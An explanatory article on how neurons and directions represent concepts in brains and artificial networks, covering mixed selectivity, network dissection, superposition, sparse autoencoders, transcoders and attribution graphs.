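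Mixed selectivity can be useful. Suppose an animal must press a button when exactly one of two lights is on, which is exclusive-or again. If every cell responds to only one light, no threshold on a weighted sum of their activity gives the right answer. Adding a cell that fires only when both lights are on solves the problem. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, describe the general trade-off. When cells respond to random-looking mixtures, later cells can perform many different tasks using simple weighted sums, but what they learn carries over poorly to new situations. When responses are more orderly, learning carries over better, but later cells can perform fewer tasks this way.

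On the population view, the basic object is a point in the brain's equivalent of activation space, which has one axis for each recorded cell. The point moves as the animal acts, but it usually stays close to a flat subspace or curved manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are cells. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes each cell, on this view, as a projection of the shared state, so any one cell gives only partial information about that state.

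Bayones and colleagues report, for example, that in motor areas the activity for preparing a movement and for carrying it out can occupy different subspaces, which allows an animal to plan without moving too early. In the simplest case, a muscle would respond to the sum of two cells' firing rates. If planning speeds up one cell by five pulses per second and slows the other by five, the sum stays the same and the muscle doesn't move. Someone recording only the first cell would see a strong response and could easily mistake it for a command to move.

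*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) cites an experiment that makes it less likely that low-dimensional patterns in brain activity are only a convenient statistical summary. Sadtler and colleagues had animals control a device through electrodes in the brain, then changed the rule that turned their brain activity into output. The animals adapted only if the new rule called for patterns within their usual low-dimensional set. The set therefore predicted what the animals could learn, which labels for single cells were not designed to do.

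*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) traces the term "neural population doctrine" to a 2019 article by Saxena and Cunningham, who proposed that populations of neurons are the brain's functional unit. Some researchers see this idea as a replacement for the neuron doctrine, and *The pernicious danger of cortical brain maps* (2022) presents it that way.

Others think single cells remain informative. Bayones and colleagues call single-cell analysis "indispensable" because it shows what a cell responds to, how quickly and how reliably. In many sensory systems, this is still among the most direct descriptions available. Concept cells, which respond to one person across different photographs and even to that person's written name, also support this view.

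Ostojic and Fusi show that single-cell and population researchers use the same table of data, with a row for each cell and a column for each experimental condition. Single-cell researchers study the rows, and population researchers study the columns. Studying only the columns can miss something, because population geometry usually depends only on the distances and angles between points. Rotating the axes doesn't change these, so researchers can't tell from them whether each cell responds to one variable or every cell responds to a mixture. They can tell from the rows, which may also show that cells with mixed responses fall into a few distinct groups.

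A description with one unit per concept can be correct even when the underlying system uses many. *Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations* (Lynch, 2025) proves this for a class of idealised networks. In the detailed networks, several cells represent each concept, and some may fail. As long as enough survive, the network recognises the same concepts as a simpler one with a single reliable cell for each. The proof needs two simpler networks, one to guarantee that cells fire when they should and one to guarantee that they stay silent when they should. It assumes that concepts form trees without shared parts and that the networks don't learn. Real cells with mixed selectivity may be harder to simplify in this way.

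The single cell therefore seems to be a more useful unit in some parts of the brain than in others. Labels for single cells work fairly well in the early sensory areas and the brain's navigation system, but much less well in areas that combine perception, memory and planning.

### A neuroscientist's methods on a known machine

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows the right answer for a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system people already understand, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors and the connections among them, accurately enough to simulate it running games. Jonas and Kording therefore started with a complete wiring diagram.

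"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treats three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a microprocessor's behaviours and removes transistors one at a time to see whether each game still starts. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that one game happens to need while it starts and another does not. It would therefore be a mistake to call a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", as the usual logic of such experiments would suggest.

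Measuring what each transistor responds to was no better. A few seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the examples shown had a direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also tried a population method, reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but finding these real signals did little to explain how the chip carries out a program. Engineers explain it in terms of registers, adders and a repeated cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Most of these parts consist of many transistors, and neither the wiring diagram nor the recordings revealed them.

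A complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough by itself to explain the worm's behaviour, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*.

There are several objections to comparing chips with brains, and Jonas and Kording raise some of them. Brains work in parallel and evolved without a designer, and their cells have far more inputs than a transistor. The experiments also covered only the start of each game. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, removing transistors might have been more revealing. Donkey Kong and Pitfall also differ in the program held in memory, so looking for that difference in the processor's transistors was bound to fail. A brain has no such separate program, and much of what an animal learns is in its connections.

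The essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, by a neuroscientist, objects that engineers deliberately isolate the levels of a computer from one another, so that chip designers don't need to know about games or game programmers about transistors. Learning and development adjust all of a brain together and gradually, which may tie its parts more closely to things in the world. Training does much the same to an artificial network. This would explain why researchers can find single cells that respond to one person, and can erase particular memories in animals, but learn little from probing a chip in similar ways. The essay offers this as a guess, and its author doubts that such findings fully explain how either system works.

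These objections limit what the study shows but don't refute it. Standard methods can give convincing but wrong answers even with perfect data, though the study can't show how often this happens when they are applied to brains.

### Do artificial neurons correspond to synapses?

In *Deep neural networks as nested dynamical systems*, Spivak and Hosgood (2021) argue that the usual comparison with the brain matches the wrong parts. They match artificial neurons with synapses, because an artificial neuron has weights that change during learning, and in a brain it is the strengths of synapses that change. They match the wires that carry information between artificial neurons with nerve cells.

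Their argument is a way of redrawing the network. They first replace each wire with a pair, one for the activation going forward and one for the correction that training sends back. Then they pull the backward wire at the neuron's output around to the other side, so that the neuron becomes a box with its inputs inside:

```
usual drawing:     a, b, c  -->  M  -->  output

nested drawing:    [ M:  [a]  [b]  [c] ]  -->  output
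```

Spivak and Hosgood compare M to a manager who listens to three workers, trusts some more than others and reports a combined answer. In a deeper network, each worker manages a smaller team. The new drawing clearly shows that workers on the same team never communicate. In control engineers' diagrams, the boxes can communicate, but the wiring never changes. Spivak and Hosgood use category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure, to define a type of system whose parts can communicate and whose wiring can change. They call its applications "as yet unexplored".

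The redrawing is valid, but the conclusion about brains depends on where the weights go. In the exclusive-or diagram each weight is on a line, so the usual comparison already matches changing strengths with synapses. Spivak and Hosgood put the weights inside the dot, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. They match artificial neurons with synapses, but a typical synapse joins one cell to one other and has one strength, whereas an artificial neuron with a hundred inputs has a hundred weights. They also match wires with nerve cells, but a wire in an ordinary network passes on a number unchanged, while a nerve cell combines thousands of inputs. They agree that nerve cells are more than wires and reply that the wires in the nested drawing have become boxes, which can do more. That helps with the general systems they propose, but in an ordinary network those boxes still only supply numbers to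 a weighted sum.

Their complaint about missing communication applies more to classic layers than to transformers, because transformers have attention heads that move information between positions. For an ordinary network, the two drawings describe the same function, so no experiment could distinguish them. Resemblance to the brain is a poor reason to prefer one.

### What carries over to artificial networks

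The evidence about dendrites doesn't apply to artificial neurons, which have no branches or receptors. The formula y = f(w·x + b) describes an artificial neuron completely, because engineers built it that way. If brain cells turn out to be much more complicated, the word "neuron" is misleading, but the neuron-and-connection picture could still be a good account of the machine. Similarly, a brain cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston is not evidence that a neuron in a language model represents one person.

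The evidence about populations is more relevant because the reasoning behind it depends on very little biology. It requires many units that respond to mixtures of things, and later units that take weighted sums of those units' responses. Artificial networks certainly have the weighted sums, but whether their neurons respond to mixtures has to be tested in those networks. He and colleagues list mixed selectivity among the problems the two fields share, alongside "polysemantic" artificial neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

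Such experiments are far easier on artificial networks. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers can record every neuron's response to any input, read every weight, remove any neuron precisely and look up all of the network's training data. Jonas and Kording had almost the same access to their chip, but that access did not reveal which groups of transistors to treat as parts.

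## Do single artificial neurons stand for single concepts?

Early tests of artificial neurons were much like the frog experiment. Researchers showed a trained network many inputs, picked out those that activated one neuron most strongly, and looked for something they had in common. They often found a shared feature, such as dogs or wheels. But to conclude that the neuron is a meaningful part, researchers must also show that it does better on this test than other quantities in the same layer.

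Researchers usually compare single neurons with directions. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the activations in a layer, such as 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2 in a layer with two neurons. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on every other. The neuron-and-connection picture depends on these single-neuron directions being special.

The network view doesn't need each neuron to stand for a whole object. Three neurons, one for large or small, one for red or blue and one for round or square, can distinguish eight kinds of object. Each neuron has a clear label, though none stands for small red squares. This is called a distributed representation because each object is represented by several neurons together. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986, which also showed that networks can learn such representations. *Mechanistic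 Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gives the example of a list of numbers that represents a word, with separate directions for singular or plural, male or female, and large or small. These directions may or may not line up with single numbers in the list. Olah counts the representation as distributed either way, so calling a representation distributed doesn't settle whether single neurons have meanings.

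### Random directions and rotated axes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in the space of activations. They used a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, an image classifier. They selected the images that most activated a neuron and those that scored highest along a random direction, using only images the networks had not trained on, and judged by eye whether the images in each set resembled one another. In the digit network, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. For AlexNet, the photographs selected by neurons and by random directions looked about equally coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, not in the individual neurons.

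Four years later Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a measurement. They studied convolutional networks, in which each neuron applies the same weights at every place in the image and so produces a map of where it is active. Bau and colleagues assembled a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron they found the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% across the whole collection, and compared these with the region people had marked for a concept:

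score = area in both regions / area in either region

A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04.

They then took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and replaced them with 256 new axes produced by a random rotation. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotation loses no information because the next layer's weights can undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this by retraining the later layers of a similar network, which reached 51.9% accuracy with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore work about as well whether or not its axes mean anything to a person.

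The threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach a score of 0.04 when they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only about a quarter of the concepts match any neuron, and that even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of neurons pass. The lenient threshold can't explain the effect of rotation, because Bau and colleagues applied the same threshold before and after, but many of these neurons are detectors only in a loose sense. The 2023 paper also notes that the method shows what a neuron responds to, but doesn't test whether removing the neuron would affect how the network handles the concept.

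A neuron's label can also change as training continues. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise places, 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer kept their concepts. One of the others, which had responded to white dogs, came to respond to waterfalls.

### Why both results can hold

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest activations, while Bau and colleagues scored each neuron over the whole collection. Suppose one neuron's activation reaches 10 for cars and another's reaches 8 for dogs. The sum of the two activations responds to both cars and dogs. If the collection contains a few dozen very clear cars, the top images for the sum will all show cars, and someone who looks only at those will call it a car detector. Its score as a car detector over the whole collection would be much lower than those images suggest, because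 the sum is also high for many dogs.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates the same weakness with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds only to the three pets. The label "animal" fits all three, so a test that uses only those pictures gives it a perfect score. Bau and colleagues' formula also counts the animals that don't activate the neuron, so it gives "animal" 0.5 and "pet" 1.

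Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction in AlexNet whose top images all seemed to show heads, but its score for heads over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single neuron. Random directions can therefore have coherent top images, as Szegedy and colleagues saw, and still match concepts less well than neurons do.

This shows only that neurons are better than random directions. Some other set of directions might be better still. The rotation experiment also doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since Bau and colleagues kept only the best label for each. Zhou and colleagues show one neuron that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

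### A neuron for curves and a neuron for cats and cars

The clearest cases on both sides come from InceptionV1, another image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in an early layer of the network that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

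The evidence for these curve detectors goes well beyond the images that excite them most, and few neurons in any network have passed so many different tests. When Olah and colleagues adjusted an image step by step to raise one neuron's activation, the result was a curve. Artificial curves excited the neuron only near its preferred orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners did not excite it strongly. When they rotated a picture that excited one neuron, its response faded and the next neuron in the family took over. The weights also make sense for a curve detector. Connections from earlier, simpler curve detectors are positive along the shape of the curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron. Neurons in later layers use the curve detectors to find circles and spirals. When the researchers set all of a curve detector's weights by hand, following their explanation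 of how it works, it behaved much like the original. They allow that curve detectors may occasionally respond to something else.

The same network contains a neuron, known as 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The images that Olah and colleagues generated for this neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property such as a pair of round shiny things. They call such a neuron "polysemantic". Similar cases had turned up before. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports a neuron near the end of an image classifier whose generated image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

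A neuron that responds to different-looking inputs isn't necessarily polysemantic. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, then combines them in neurons that respond to either, so those neurons have the single meaning "dog head". A neuron can also seem meaningless until someone thinks of the right concept. Olah and colleagues were puzzled by neurons that turned out to detect fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on which concepts people recognise as single ones.

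Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them applies to 25 pairs of meanings. Olah and colleagues called this a major obstacle to explaining networks through neurons and weights, although they thought the typical neuron, or at least some other direction in activation space, was understandable.

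### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

The evidence that single neurons stand for single concepts looked weaker in language models. The largest test of this period came in OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. To score each explanation, OpenAI had a model use it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text, then compared the predictions with the real activations.

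The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting.

A neuron may score low because it is polysemantic, because it represents a single concept that people have no word for, or because the explanation is bad. OpenAI found that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did, and that its scores rose when it was allowed to look for counterexamples and revise its explanations. The results therefore don't show that only one neuron in 300 has a meaning.

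High scores are hard to interpret too, because they only measure a correlation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and "responds to full stops" would score equally well either way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly, by checking whether each neuron responds to all and only the texts that mention its supposed concept, and whether changing the neuron changes what the model does with that concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no expected effect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* adds that OpenAI's scores were based on a biased sample, a mix of random inputs and those that activate the neuron most, and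 that measures based on such samples fail basic checks.

Barez and colleagues cite later work, from 2025 and 2026, that found the neuron activations inside language models' wide MLP layers fairly interpretable as they are.

### When the axes mean nothing

There is a mathematical reason why some networks cannot have meaningful neurons. Take a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, so that y = W2·W1·x. Let R be any rotation of the hidden layer's activation space and Rᵀ the rotation that reverses it. Then

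W2·W1 = (W2·Rᵀ)·(R·W1)

The right-hand side describes a second network. Its first matrix is R·W1, so its hidden activations are R·h instead of h, and its second matrix undoes the rotation. Both networks give the same output for every input. Suppose that in the original, h1 measures whether a word is plural and h2 whether it is female. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new neurons are 0.71·(h1 − h2) and 0.71·(h1 + h2), and neither has a simple meaning. If training depends only on the outputs, it does not favor either network.

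A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom. If the two hidden neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, applying ReLU before or after the rotation makes a difference:

```
original axes:   (1, -1)  --ReLU-->  (1, 0)

rotated axes:    (1, -1)  --rotate-->       (1.41, 0)
                          --ReLU-->         (1.41, 0)
                          --rotate back-->  (1, -1)
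```

The original network passes on (1, 0) and the rotated one passes on (1, −1), so they are no longer equivalent. Such a layer has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. The MLP layers of a transformer and the layers of a convolutional network have one, but the residual stream does not, so rotating it along with the matrices that read from and write to it leaves the model unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argues that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense in a privileged basis, and usually reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis.

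Bau and colleagues could rotate AlexNet's layer without changing the network's output because they rotated it after applying the nonlinear function. The next step was a weighted sum, whose weights can be adjusted to undo the rotation. The nonlinear function had already influenced what the neurons learned during training, which would explain why the original axes matched more concepts than rotated ones.

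A privileged basis makes meanings more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Olah compares it to computer memory. Processors have instructions that work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep each item in its own bytes, although they could scatter its bits anywhere. How strongly meanings tend to line up with neurons also depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of AlexNet, one with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer. That version was slightly more accurate, at 50.5% against about 50.0%, but far fewer of its neurons matched concepts. The researchers guess that rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its internal axes during training.

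### Five features in two dimensions

Even with a privileged basis, a layer may have fewer neurons than concepts to represent. InceptionV1 seems to have this problem. One of its middle layers has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons, most of which mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues found this surprising, because the network already had a clean car detector. They suggested that the mixing saves neurons, and that it does little harm because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

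They called this superposition, which now means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this. Their network compresses a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = W·x, and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b). Each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature.

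When a trained network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number it keeps depends on how rare the features are. When all five are always active, the network keeps the two most important, at right angles to each other, and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged in a pentagon.

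The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Its five features have directions of length 1 at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and each feature is either off (0) or on (1). The network's state is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the state and that feature's direction, adding a bias of −0.309, and applying ReLU. Two directions 72° apart have a dot product of 0.309, and two directions 144° apart have a dot product of −0.809.

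If only the feature at 0° is on, the bias lowers its reading to 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 and its two neighbours' readings to 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. The other two totals are negative, so ReLU turns them into 0. The five readings are therefore correct, except that the active feature's is too low. Trained networks compensate by using slightly longer directions.

| Features that are on | Reading at 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
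|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 72° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can recover two neighbouring features when both are on, but not two features 144° apart. When the features at 0° and 144° are both on, the sum for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network detects neither. The feature at 72° is off, but because it overlaps with both, its output is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309.

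Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 77% of inputs have no features on, 20% have exactly one, and only 2.3% have two or more. Even then, half of the possible pairs cause no confusion. A network that reserved its two dimensions for two features would never confuse those two, but it would miss the other three, at least one of which is on for 14% of inputs. If each feature were on half the time, 81% of inputs would have two or more on, and the overlaps would often cause confusion.

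The nonlinear readout is essential because without ReLU, every overlap reaches the output. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer with many dimensions can also fit many more features than the pentagon. A thousand dimensions allow only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random directions in a thousand dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03.

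The pentagon's two dimensions have no simple meaning if we read them as neurons. The horizontal one is positive for the features at 0°, 72° and 288°, and the vertical one for those at 72° and 144°. They aren't strictly neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on them, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

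This gives a possible reason why image classifiers have more clean neurons than language models do. Language is full of things that matter but seldom come up, such as the names of particular people, and rare features can share neurons with little interference. The theory also predicts which features will share neurons. The small networks tended to represent features that occur together with directions at right angles, and to let features that rarely occur together overlap. This fits the way cars and dogs share neurons in InceptionV1.

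Elhage and colleagues go further and suggest that real networks noisily imitate much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, the neuron-and-connection picture would correctly describe the imagined larger network but be misleading about the real one. They caution that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over from toy networks to real ones.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

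"Polysemantic" and "in superposition" mean different things, though people often treat them as the same. A neuron is called polysemantic when researchers observe it responding to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour for each of those things, which few studies have checked. Superposition is one explanation for the observed responses, namely that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

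If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, they can't each have their own neuron. But neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. The linear network with features for "plural" and "female" had two neurons for two features, and a rotation by 45 degrees made both neurons respond to both features. This can happen in nonlinear layers too. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic although the layer had enough for every feature, and they conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

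One experiment by Zhou and colleagues bears on this, although they didn't design it to test superposition. They simplified AlexNet and tripled the number of neurons in its last convolutional layer, from 256 to 768. Accuracy hardly changed, but many more concepts gained a detector. One would expect this if concepts had been sharing neurons for lack of space, but also if more neurons simply offered more chances of a match. Increasing the layer to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons added few new concepts, which might mean that the network had run out of useful ones.

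The distinction affects how to recover the features. If the axes are only rotated, a suitable rotation will give each feature its own axis, and there will be no more axes than neurons. No rotation can do this for a layer in superposition, so one has to search for a larger set of overlapping directions, as sparse autoencoders do.

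## Are directions in activation space better units than neurons?

If a layer represents features as overlapping directions, examining one neuron at a time won't reveal them, but measuring along the right directions might. Much recent interpretability research depends on this idea, known as the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space, and that how far the activations lie along that direction is the strength of the concept.

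Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that a layer's activations h are a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, multiplied by the features' strengths z:

h = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + ...

Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read each strength back, at least approximately:

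b1·h ≈ z1

The feature adds the vector a1 to the activations, and the probe b1 measures the feature's strength. The two can point in different directions. Suppose that in a layer with two dimensions, "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1). A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happy strength of 3 has the activations (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) gives 2 for "cat", and the probe (0, 1) gives 3 for "happy". The distance along the cat vector would be 5, because the happy vector points partly the same way. "The direction of a concept" can therefore mean either the vector that the concept adds or the probe that measures it.

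The two claims also differ in how many dimensions they require. Suppose there are m possible features and at most k are active at once. If any method of reading them is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. If each feature has to be read with a weighted sum, Garg and colleagues prove that about k²·log(m) dimensions are enough and that no arrangement can use many fewer. Either way, a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, as superposition requires. But doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the dimensions needed in the first case and quadruples them in the second. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the weighted sum, as a neuron in the next layer does, hardly reduces the number needed.

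There is good evidence that networks represent some concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues cite successful linear probes for many concepts in many models, and experiments in which adding a single direction changed a model's behaviour as intended. Those methods usually start from a concept a researcher has chosen, so finding directions without knowing the concepts in advance requires a different method.

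### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each list of activations x, it does the following:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary, f = ReLU(W·(x − c) + e). Here W is a matrix of learned weights, and c and e are learned biases. ReLU sets most of the strengths to zero.
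2. The decoder adds up the directions, x̂ = c + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + ..., where each d has length 1.
3. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce |x − x̂|² + λ·(f1 + f2 + ...).

The first part of the loss measures how badly the sum reconstructs the activations. The second part penalizes the total strength, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. After training, researchers look at the texts on which a direction is strong and try to name it.

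The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why the penalty is necessary. If only the feature at 0° is on, the activations are (1, 0). The dictionary can reconstruct them exactly either with that one direction at a strength of 1 or with the directions at 72° and 288°, each at a strength of 1.62. The penalty is λ in the first case and 3.24·λ in the second, so training favours the single correct feature.

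The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths, which researchers call shrinkage. With one active direction of true strength 1, the loss for an estimated strength s is (1 − s)² + λ·s, which is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives 0.9 instead of 1. One remedy is the Top-k autoencoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, with k often between 32 and 150.

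More powerful methods than sparse autoencoders exist for finding sparse sums. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) avoided them in *Towards Monosemanticity*, partly because those methods might recover features that the network can't access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at recovering features.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output:

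output of MLP layer ≈ c + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + ...,  with f computed from its input

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder approximates how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP layer with a transcoder and trace how earlier features produce later ones.

### Thousands of features from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the method on a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 directions in detail. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionary they studied had separate directions for DNA sequences, Arabic script and Hebrew, and no neuron had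 Hebrew text among the examples that activated it most strongly.

One member of the team rated how interpretable features and neurons were without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation, weak to strong. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while 0 meant that the rater couldn't even guess what the neuron represented. Only one person did the rating, scoring 412 sets of examples from 162 features and neurons, but the gap is large.

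The features' effects on the output are stronger evidence, because the autoencoder's training didn't use those effects. Removing the DNA feature made the model worse at predicting DNA. When the team held a feature at a high value, the model wrote text that matched the feature. They also asked Anthropic's model Claude to judge, from a description of a feature or neuron, which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

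Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. When Anthropic announced its own result, it said it hoped the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

Researchers have scaled sparse autoencoders and transcoders to large language models. Barez and colleagues cite 2025 work in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used up to 30 million transcoder features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

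### Features as the new dots

A list of features doesn't explain a computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work of explaining a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. They regard neurons as poor parts, and attention heads as no better, since a head can also do several unrelated things. Attribution graphs still show nodes that influence one another through connections, but the nodes are features instead of neurons.

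Ameisen and colleagues build such a graph for one prompt at a time. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace the MLP neurons. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then run the original model on the prompt, record where its attention heads move information from and how it rescales its activations, and hold both fixed. They add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the original MLPs. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

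With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier dots:

strength of a line = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

If the earlier feature has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. The later feature becomes active if its total input passes its threshold. Other dots stand for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the corrections. No lines lead into a correction, so its causes are left unexplained.

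For example, the researchers gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". A simplified version of the graph looks like this:

```
"Digital"   --> say D first   --+
"Analytics" --> say A second  --+--> say "DAG" --> output "DAG"
"Group"     --> say G third   --+
```

Other features, such as one for being inside an acronym, also feed into the output. Each box in the drawing is a group of similar features that the researchers assembled by hand. A full graph can have millions of lines even for a short prompt. Automatic pruning removes about nine-tenths of the dots and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%, but often leaves hundreds of dots and tens of thousands of lines.

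The lines in an attribution graph apply to only one prompt, while the connections in the original drawing have the same weights for every input. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between features without choosing a prompt, but found them harder to interpret, because overlapping features produce many weights that seem to serve no purpose. When they limited the analysis to features active in addition problems, they could interpret most of the connections.

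The graph may also describe the replacement better than the original model. Without the corrections, and with attention running normally, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same most likely next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens the model predicted with over 80% confidence. When the researchers removed one feature and measured the effect on others, the results agreed reasonably well with the graph (rank correlation 0.72), but the discrepancies built up over many layers.

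A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify too much. For a question about Copenhagen, a graph made with an ordinary transcoder for each layer had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. In the cross-layer version, these became features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other across layers in the longer one. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism.

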